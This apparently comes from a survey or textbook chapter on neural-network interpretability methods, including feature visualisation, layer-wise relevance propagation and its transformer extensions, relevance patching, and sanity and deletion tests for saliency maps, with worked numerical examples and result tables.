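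Knowing that the function never decreases as its input grows doesn't help, as the example shows, and neither does knowing that it is convex (curving only upwards). Exact prediction is possible if the function is constant or a straight line with a single input, but not if it is a weighted sum of two inputs. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1), f is 1 and g is 0. The gradient, an attribution method, distinguishes these two functions by showing what the visualisation doesn't, that f depends only on the first input and g only on the second.

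The theorems describe the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces units that share a visualisation but behave differently. People in the first human study were right 82% of the time, so the optimised image clearly helps for many units, but nobody knows how to tell in advance which ones. One hint is that people found units easier to interpret when the path from a photograph to the optimised image was closer to a straight line, though the correlation was modest (0.36 in magnitude).

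Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, including real examples.

### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL, a method Görgün and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates an image whose activations inside the network are distributed like those of real images, rather than one that maximises the activation. To visualise a class, it records each channel's activations at several layers for 50 photographs of that class, then adjusts the generated image until its activations are similarly distributed.

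VITAL sorts each channel's activations before comparing them. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 0 and 2 in the generated image, and the sorted averages for the photographs are 4, 3 and 1. VITAL compares 5 with 4, 2 with 3 and 0 with 1, giving a mean squared difference of 1. The comparison ignores where activations occur in the image but reflects how many are high. If stripes filled the whole image, a stripe-detecting channel would be active everywhere, while in photographs of zebras it is active only on the animal. This mismatch discourages the repeated patterns common in older visualisations.

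For units inside the network, matching alone could reproduce irrelevant background. A unit that responds to birds' beaks may have reference images full of grass, which would activate the grass channels in all of them. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, computed with LRP. The grass contributes nothing to the beak unit, so this weighting removes it.

Görgün and colleagues first tested whether models could recognise the generated class images. The table gives results for ResNet50, a widely used classifier. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, was not used to make the images. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics, and "Fourier" is the standard frequency-based method.

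| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

CLIP's result is more informative, and VITAL came close to real photographs. Using test images as references instead of the network's own training images changed the result little, and CLIP still recognised 61.6%.

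The researchers also ran a version of the occlusion test with 42 people. For units inside the network, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with the Fourier method's. These results cover only nine units and compare VITAL with other optimised images, so they don't show whether it helps people more than the real photographs it works from, a question raised by the earlier human studies.

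On average, VITAL's images activated inner units slightly more than the 50 real images that activated each unit most, while the MACO and Fourier images activated them less. This is strange because MACO and Fourier are designed to maximise activation, and it may mean that these older methods were not working at their best on this network.

VITAL partly answers the objection about paths, because it makes activations in early and middle layers resemble those of real images. But Görgün and colleagues don't report a layer-by-layer test like the one Geirhos and colleagues proposed. That test compares whole patterns of activation, including their positions, while VITAL matches only the distribution of activations within each channel. VITAL's images would probably do better on the test than older ones, but how much better is unknown. VITAL still has trouble with complicated scenes, such as an ambulance,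 and people were less confident about its images of inner units.

### From one image to a distribution

The most likely single outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that optimised images have the same problem. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a probability distribution over images, and in a space with many dimensions the image at the peak can look quite unlike almost any image drawn from the distribution.

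They propose drawing many images from a distribution that favours high activation but stays close to natural images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is how common the image x is among natural images, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high activation. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

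Suppose 90% of images give a feature an activation of 1 and the other 10% give it 3. With β = 1, the two groups get weights of 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.01. About 55% of the samples therefore come from the first group and 45% from the second, whereas maximisation would show only the second group.

Nobody has an exact formula for p(x), so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished picture, computes the feature's activation on it, and adjusts the picture slightly to increase that activation. They applied it to features they had extracted from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, with a variant of the sparse autoencoder.

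For 100 random features, raters looked at four generated images at a time without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear the common element was from 1 to 4. The four human raters gave EnergyDPS about 2.9 on average and MACO about 2, but they disagreed a good deal. One gave MACO 1.02, while another gave it 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90. Two language models also rated EnergyDPS higher. EnergyDPS scored best on two automatic measures of image quality as well, though on one of them its lead over a rival diffusion-based method was tiny.

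All of this measures whether the images are clear and natural. Nobody had to predict how a feature would respond to a new image, and Zhou and colleagues did not run the path check. Staying close to natural images should help with the path objection, but the method loses some of that closeness when it reaches high activations. For one feature, the distance between the generated images and ordinary samples from the diffusion model more than doubled as the average activation rose from about 6 to 16. The main comparison used activations of around 16.

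The old problem with learned priors also remains. When Zhou and colleagues switched to a diffusion model trained only on faces, one of the quality scores fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They accept that the explanations must be interpreted relative to the chosen prior.

### Several routes to the same activation

A single optimised image is a poor guide to a unit that can be active for more than one reason. Suppose a unit responds to wheels and to dogs' faces. If its activation is the sum of the two responses, the optimisation increases both, and the image blends wheels and faces in a way that no photograph does. If its activation is the larger of the two, the gradient passes only through the larger response. The image then shows whichever feature happens to have the larger response at the start and leaves out the other.

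Görgün and colleagues found that one channel in ResNet50 responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another to both mattresses and racing cars. To separate the things a channel responds to, they sorted the real image patches that activate it into groups and made one VITAL image per group. This works only if the image collection contains examples of each thing the channel responds to.

Patterns that activate a unit only moderately are even easier to miss. Borowski and colleagues warn that maximisation may never reveal a pattern that produces, say, 70% of a unit's highest activation. For example, Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing levels of activation for one feature in DINOv3. Images at lower levels showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. Those at the highest levels consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings.

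An optimised image can mislead a researcher who uses it to interpret an attribution map. The map of a held-out photograph shows which parts of that photograph activated the feature, and these may differ from what appears in the optimised image. For example, someone who named a feature "tennis ball" after seeing the images that activate it most strongly could easily misread the map of an empty court, where the lines might activate it instead.

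## How does relevance propagation explain a single prediction?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a real input, such as a photograph of an empty tennis court, and divides the network's score for that input among its pixels. The method dates from 2015 and now has many versions. All of them work backwards from the output, but they divide the score by different rules, and the choice of rule can change which parts of the input appear to matter.

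### The rules

Samek, Arras and colleagues describe relevance propagation in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The researcher runs the network on the input and stores every activation. The chosen output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its score before softmax, and the other outputs start with zero. Each neuron then splits its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, one layer at a time, down to the input.

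Under the basic rule, the shares are proportional to what each lower neuron contributed. Let a_j be the activation of neuron j, w_jk its weight in neuron k of the next layer, and z_jk = a_j · w_jk its contribution to neuron k. The relevance of neuron j is then

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) · R_k

If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2, they receive 6 and 4.

The shares a neuron passes to its inputs add up to its own relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the scores in the final map add up to the output. This property, called *conservation*, holds only approximately in networks with biases, because each bias counts as an extra input and keeps its share.

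The other common rules change the fraction in brackets:

| Rule | Share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j |
|---|---|
| Basic | z_jk / Σ_i z_ik |
| Epsilon | As in the basic rule, but with a small number ε added to the size of the denominator |
| Gamma | As in the basic rule, but with every positive weight multiplied by 1 + γ |
| Positive-weights | As in the basic rule, but with negative contributions set to zero |
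| Squared-weights | w_jk² / Σ_i w_ik² |

The epsilon rule helps with neurons whose inputs nearly cancel out. If the contributions are 10 and −9.9, the basic rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 100 for one input and by −99 for the other. With ε = 1, the factors are about 9.1 and −9. The neuron then passes on only 9% of its relevance, so the epsilon rule is more stable but doesn't fully conserve relevance.

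The positive-weights rule is one of the alpha-beta rules, which multiply positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves only the positive ones. The gamma rule is a milder version of the positive-weights rule and approaches it as γ grows. The squared-weights rule depends on the size of the weights, not on the input's values. Researchers use it only at the first layer, where the inputs can be negative.

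### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
y = 2h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 1), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so y = 5. The first hidden neuron contributed 4 and the second contributed 1, so their relevances are 4 and 1. The rules differ in how they pass these relevances down to the inputs.

- **Basic rule.** The inputs contributed 3 and −1 to h₁, which add up to 2. From h₁'s relevance of 4, x₁ gets 3/2 × 4 = 6 and x₂ gets −1/2 × 4 = −2. All of h₂'s relevance goes to x₂, which ends up with −2 + 1 = −1.
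- **Positive-weights rule.** The negative contribution to h₁ doesn't count, so x₁ gets all 4 and x₂ gets only the 1 from h₂.
- **Squared-weights rule.** The weights into h₁ are 1 and −1, which have equal squares, so each input gets 2. With the 1 from h₂, x₂ has 3.

The table adds gradient times input, the effect of setting one input to zero, and a second input, (1, 3).

| Method | Scores for (3, 1), where y = 5 | Scores for (1, 3), where y = 3 |
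|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (6, −1) | (0, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (0, 3) |
| Positive-weights rule | (4, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Squared-weights rule at the input layer | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Setting one input to zero | (4, −1) | (0, 1) |

For (3, 1), the three LRP rules give different answers about whether x₂ helped or hurt and which input mattered more. Each set of scores adds up to 5, so conservation doesn't show which rule is right. The rules differ because x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂. The basic rule combines the two effects, while the positive-weights rule counts only the helpful one. Under the gamma rule, the score of x₂ is negative for γ below 2/3 and positive above it, so a researcher could reverse its sign by changing γ.

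Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 4, although the basic rule gives x₁ a score of 6. Once x₁ falls from 3 to 1, h₁ is zero and can't fall further. The basic rule in effect assumes that the output would keep falling at the same rate.

Input optimisation gives yet another result. The output grows with the size of the input, so the search needs a limit, such as x₁² + x₂² = 1. Under this limit, the output peaks at 2.83, when the input is about (0.71, −0.71). Here x₂ is negative and h₂ is inactive. The optimum therefore misses the contribution of h₂ to the output for (3, 1), which was a fifth of the total.

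For the input (1, 3), h₁ is inactive and h₂ produces the whole output. Every LRP rule here assigns all the relevance to x₂, whereas someone who had seen only the optimised input would conclude that x₂ lowers the output. A search started near this sample would have found a second, lower peak at (0, 1), where only h₂ is active, but a researcher who kept only the strongest result would have discarded it.

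Setting x₂ to zero in this sample lowers the output only from 3 to 2, because x₂ was also keeping h₁ off. All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The optimised input shows what produces the largest output, LRP shows one way of dividing this sample's output, and setting an input to zero shows what the output would be without it.

### When LRP equals gradient times input

The basic rule and gradient times input agree exactly in the table, and they would for any input to this network. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule, when ε is negligible, is equivalent to gradient times input with the slope f′(z) of each nonlinear function f replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, both the slope and the ratio are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two methods return the same map for any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

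For other activation functions, the slope and the ratio f(z)/z differ. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so at z = 2 its slope is only 0.07, while the ratio is 0.48. LRP in effect uses the average slope between 0 and z, which is arguably more sensible when a neuron is near its maximum. But if f(0) is not zero, the ratio can become huge near z = 0. The sigmoid is about 0.5 there, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the slope is never more than 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoids, with the relevance concentrated on a few features, and they suspect that these large ratios are the reason.

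Networks that multiply activations together need further rules. Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, contain gates that multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. Samek and colleagues favour giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They tested this on the validation questions for a network that answers questions about pictures. For questions about whether two objects had the same shape, "shape" was the word that most often appeared among LRP's top three, but it was not among the leading words for gradient times input. This makes LRP's choice look more sensible, but it is weaker evidence about what the network used.

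In ReLU networks, the basic rule has the same weaknesses as the gradient. For the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it also gives x a score of zero, because it assigns the entire output to the bias.

### Why different layers need different rules

A more common problem with the basic rule is noise. Gradients become increasingly erratic in deep networks, and maps made with the basic rule become speckled and hard to read. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend changing the rule on the way down:

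- Near the output, use the epsilon rule, or the basic rule if the layers compute something simple.
- In the convolutional layers below, favour positive contributions with the gamma rule or an alpha-beta rule, because it is hard to separate the helpful and harmful effects of individual pixels there.
- At the first layer, use a rule suited to the input, such as the squared-weights rule for inputs that can take any value. Pixels have a limited range, and a separate rule takes this into account.

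A theory called deep Taylor decomposition partly justifies this mixture. It compares the activations feeding each neuron with a reference point and divides the neuron's relevance according to the differences. Different reference points lead to different rules. The basic rule corresponds to a reference at zero, far from the actual activations, while the epsilon and gamma rules correspond to closer ones. LRP therefore depends on a reference, as other additive methods do, but the reference is easy to overlook because it is built into the rule.

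Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, tested whether using different rules in different layers helps. Their mixture used the basic or epsilon rule near the output and an alpha-beta rule with α = 2 in the convolutional layers, and divided relevance equally at the input. They used photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, including ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and computed how much of the positive relevance fell inside the correct box. The table gives the averages for objects that fill at most a quarter of the picture.

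| Rules | Pascal VOC photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 30.7% | 39.7% |
| Basic rule throughout | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Positive-weights rule throughout | 16.3% | 30.6% |
| Relevance spread evenly over the picture | 10.0% | 12.8% |

The positive-weights rule did better than the basic rule on ImageNet but worse on Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain that Pascal VOC photographs often show several kinds of object, and the positive-weights rule tends to highlight all of them whichever class the researcher asks about.

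The measure assumes that the network relied on the object. The researchers checked this by covering either the object or the background, and found that covering the object lowered the network's score more. The assumption is reasonable on average, but the measure can still give a correct map a low score. For example, a faithful map of the horse classifier that had learned to rely on a source tag would have scored badly, because the tag lies outside the horse.

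### Do the maps depend on the later layers?

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argued in *When Explanations Lie* that the positive-weights rule has a more basic fault. Its maps hardly depend on the network's later layers, which determine the class, so the maps can't explain the decision.

The argument applies when relevance passes through many layers in shares that are never negative. For example, suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

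| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.4998, 0.5002) |

After five layers the two maps are practically the same. Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed on 150% and −50%, which also add up to 100%, the difference between the maps would double at every layer.

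Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices with no negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The product converges more slowly in convolutional layers, where each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below.

The prediction was tested on 200 validation images with two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In a picture of a Persian cat and a spaniel, the positive-weights rule gave nearly identical maps for the two animals. Another test started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how similar the results became, with 1 meaning the same direction. Nearly all the modified backward methods reached at least 0.99. In a network with only six layers, the positive-weights rule typically exceeded 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and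 β = 1 also converged, though more slowly. Much larger values of α reduced the convergence but gave noisy maps.

The basic rule was not affected, since it matches gradient times input in these networks. DeepLIFT was not affected either. This related method compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. The squared-weights rule also has no negative shares, so the theorem covers it, but researchers normally use it in only one layer.

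Defenders of LRP can answer that they no longer recommend using the positive-weights rule throughout a network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had already reported that applying the same rule to every layer barely distinguishes between classes, while mixing rules across layers does. Samek and colleagues accept that the positive-weights rule is often not selective enough for image classifiers, though they found it worked well for their question-answering network.

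Mixing the rules only partly solves the problem. Sixt and colleagues found that using the basic rule in VGG-16's several fully connected layers near the output could change how bright each region of the map was, but not which details stood out within it. In ResNet-50, which has only one such layer, the maps still converged.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a different defence, which treats relevance as the result of many random paths through the network. Each path starts at the output of the small network above and moves down at random, with probabilities proportional to the positive contributions. For the input (3, 1), a path goes through h₁ to x₁ with probability 4/5 and through h₂ to x₂ with probability 1/5. Multiplying these probabilities by the output of 5 gives (4, 1), the same result as the positive-weights rule.

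The paper extends this idea to negative weights by adding a second player, who takes over whenever the route crosses a negative weight. At each neuron, the current player chooses whether to stop and where to go next. The paper proves that one version of the game yields the gradient and another yields the whole alpha-beta family, which earlier work had not put in the same framework.

The journeys contain more information than the map, because two very different sets of journeys can end at the same pixels in the same proportions. When the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, the distribution of journeys changed sharply from the first altered layer, even where the map still looked similar, so the calculation behind the map does depend on the later layers. But the researchers accept that the criticism of the maps stands, and someone looking at a heat map doesn't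 see the journeys. In a vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model), the researchers' own unmodified method kept more of the map's structure after randomisation than any other method they tested.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues for reading relevance maps as displays of the input information that the network uses, not as scores. This would explain why the maps often show clear outlines of objects. It would also mean that a pixel's brightness isn't its share of the prediction.

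### LRP for transformers

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that the original rules don't cover. The most important is attention, which lets each token take in information from other tokens. The network computes a matching score for each pair of tokens, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide the relevance between them.

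An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations also applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the other main part of a transformer, its feed-forward blocks. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced rules for the missing steps:

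- When the network multiplies two quantities, each gets half the relevance of their product.
- At a softmax with inputs x_i and outputs s_i, each input gets x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j), where R_i is the relevance of output i.
- Normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, passes the relevance on unchanged.

For example, suppose two tokens have values of 5 and 10 and attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the result is 4 + 2 = 6. If the result's relevance is also 6, CP-LRP assigns 4 and 2 to the values. AttnLRP assigns 2 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights. The softmax rule then passes the weights' relevance to the matching scores. If the scores are 1.39 and 0, they receive relevance of −0.55 and 0. The first is negative because more attention to the first token would lower the result, since its value is smaller. The rest of the relevance goes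 to a hidden bias, so AttnLRP does not keep the total constant at this step.

To test the maps, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches from the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. A good map should produce a large gap between the two resulting curves. The table gives the size of this gap for the language model LLaMa 2 and a vision transformer. The "weighted attention" method combines the attention weights of all layers with their gradients.

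| Method | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | LLaMa 2, film reviews | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 7.85 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| Weighted attention | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

AttnLRP did best in every column, but the reasons differed between models. In the vision transformer, almost all the improvement came from using the gamma rule in the ordinary layers, and the new attention rules added little. The new rules clearly helped in the language model, and helped even more in Mixtral, a language model with additional softmax steps. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

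*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's rules for products can produce different maps for networks that compute exactly the same function. The rules split relevance equally between two factors, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. If a network computes (a × b) × c, then c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each. If it computes a × (b × c), then a gets half.

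The same paper compared LRP scores with the effect of removing each token on its own. The scores matched the effects better when LRP skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. This seems to contradict the results of Achtibat and colleagues, but their test removes many tokens in sequence. As in the small network, the effect of removing one input can differ from its share of the output, so a method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

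*Playing the Network Backward* found a similar split in a vision transformer. It adjusted its game to favour the strongest routes and tested the result on 565 images with exact outlines of the objects. The adjusted method scored 0.711 for how well its maps matched the outlines, ahead of 0.644 for the best existing methods. But when parts of the image were removed in order from highest-scoring to lowest, the network's score fell faster with AttnLRP's ranking than with the adjusted method's. Sharper maps fit the object better, but they can leave out parts of the background that the network used.

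AttnLRP also gives every neuron a relevance, which helps researchers decide which ones to examine. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it continued with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded strongly to Wikipedia sentences about cold weather. The researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron that they had linked to sweets, and the model then placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons can affect the answer, but because both were changed at once, it doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the "cold" neuron.

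### Relevance patching in language models

*Activation patching* is a more systematic way to test an internal component. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly, but it takes a separate run for each component. *Attribution patching* is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components.

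In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) kept this method but replaced the gradient with the corresponding factor from LRP. They tested it on sentences like "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They swapped the names in the second prompt of each pair. The table shows how closely each approximation correlated with activation patching over 100 pairs. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

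| Model and component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large, attention | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| GPT-2 Large, feed-forward blocks | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B, feed-forward blocks | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

Relevance patching turned a useless approximation into a very good one for the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. A likely reason is that its rules treat the scaling in normalisation layers as constant, whereas the gradient follows every small change in it. The gains were smaller for attention, where GPT-2 Small's results became slightly worse. The results were weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is a concern because current language models are generally much larger.

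Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find groups of features that make a small model's verbs agree with their subjects. They chose the features with 300 examples and tested them on 100 held-out ones. In the test, they kept the selected features active, replaced the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each example.

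LRP is not necessarily the best way to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks behind a model's behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several methods for doing this. On one test of subject–verb agreement, AttnLRP scored 1.23 and integrated gradients 1.25, while the paper's own method, which learns its scores through training, reached 1.51.

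## What goes wrong when a study relies on one method?

If a study uses only one explanation method, nothing in the study can expose that method's mistakes. People tend to judge an attribution map by whether it looks sensible, but it can look sensible for reasons that have little to do with the network. Researchers have therefore designed tests that a poor method should fail. These have revealed real failures, though some of the tests turned out to measure something other than what their designers intended.

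### Randomising the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using a fixed formula and no trained network, yet its output for a photograph can look very much like an attribution map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this comparison to argue that looking at attribution maps is a poor way to judge them, and proposed two tests instead.

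The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a photograph classifier. After each step, the researchers compared the new map with the original. A map that stays the same when all the weights are random can't depend on what the network learned.

In the second test, the researchers trained new networks on the same images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks could still only guess on new images. The researchers then compared maps of the same test images from networks trained on the correct labels and networks trained on the shuffled ones. If a map of a CT scan looked the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, we could learn nothing from it about how scans relate to diagnoses.

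| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the class score for each pixel | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds up the activations and keeps the positive part | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU | The map hardly changed |
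| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map | The map hardly changed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply each input value, or its difference from a baseline, by a gradient | The signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible |

A small example explains the mixed result in the last row. Suppose four pixels have values of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and each pixel's score is its value multiplied by its gradient. Gradients of 1, −2, 3 and 1 give scores of 10, −20, 0 and 0. New random gradients of −1, 1, −2 and 2 give scores of −10, 10, 0 and 0. The signs have flipped, but both maps mark the two bright pixels. In Inception v3, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs. Software that displays only the size of each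 score would therefore show much the same bird for a trained network and a partly random one.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing a network's weights changed the saliency maps from every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified, including DeepLIFT. It also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, some of the change in the maps may be noise.

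### What does a failed test mean?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the images used. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit, so a faithful map of a trained network should mark the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, in which case the two maps look alike even though the method has described both networks correctly.

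They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.
- They put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label.

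The network was about 77% accurate on the paired photographs. The guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient gave the same result, so both methods passed.

This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights, but that doesn't help someone who uses the method on ordinary photographs, where the maps of a trained and a random network would still look alike. Yona and Greenfeld accept that their version of the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and suggest comparing methods on tasks designed for the purpose.

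Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. Researchers often compare the maps with a similarity index called SSIM, one factor of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the same patch of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 gives a value of about 0.5, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so a method that produced random dots would do almost perfectly on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics like those of noise, which may explain some of their success in the test.

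Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the lake matter. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equal-sized groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group's activations are five times as large as the other's. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is only about 6%. In ResNet-34, connections that carry activations past a layer preserved much of the pattern of class scores when the researchers randomised that layer.

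Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation and LRP score poorly in tests that randomise the network's weights. Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on LRP. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, rather than to rank the methods that pass.

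*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) introduced two repaired versions of the test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) compared them with the original. One version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise in the maps. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the differences.

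The other version measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is random. It sorts the scores into bins, finds the share p_i in each bin and computes the entropy:

ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i

The result is the relative rise in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. For example, if 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69, a 113% increase.

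This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and above SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. The original test had led to the opposite conclusion. All the methods responded to randomisation to some degree, and none was best on every combination of network and data. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests, with 1 as perfect. One of the repaired versions beat the original in all 16 comparisons, often by a small margin, but no version scored above 0.74. A map that doesn't change when the weights do is still useless for finding faults in a network, but a slightly better score on this test is little reason to choose one method over another.

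### Deleting the most important features

Much of the evidence for AttnLRP comes from deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked parts of an input and measure how far the network's output falls. The common objection is that an input with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The classifier ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it because it had never trained on such pictures.

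They therefore proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means that the map found more of the useful pixels.

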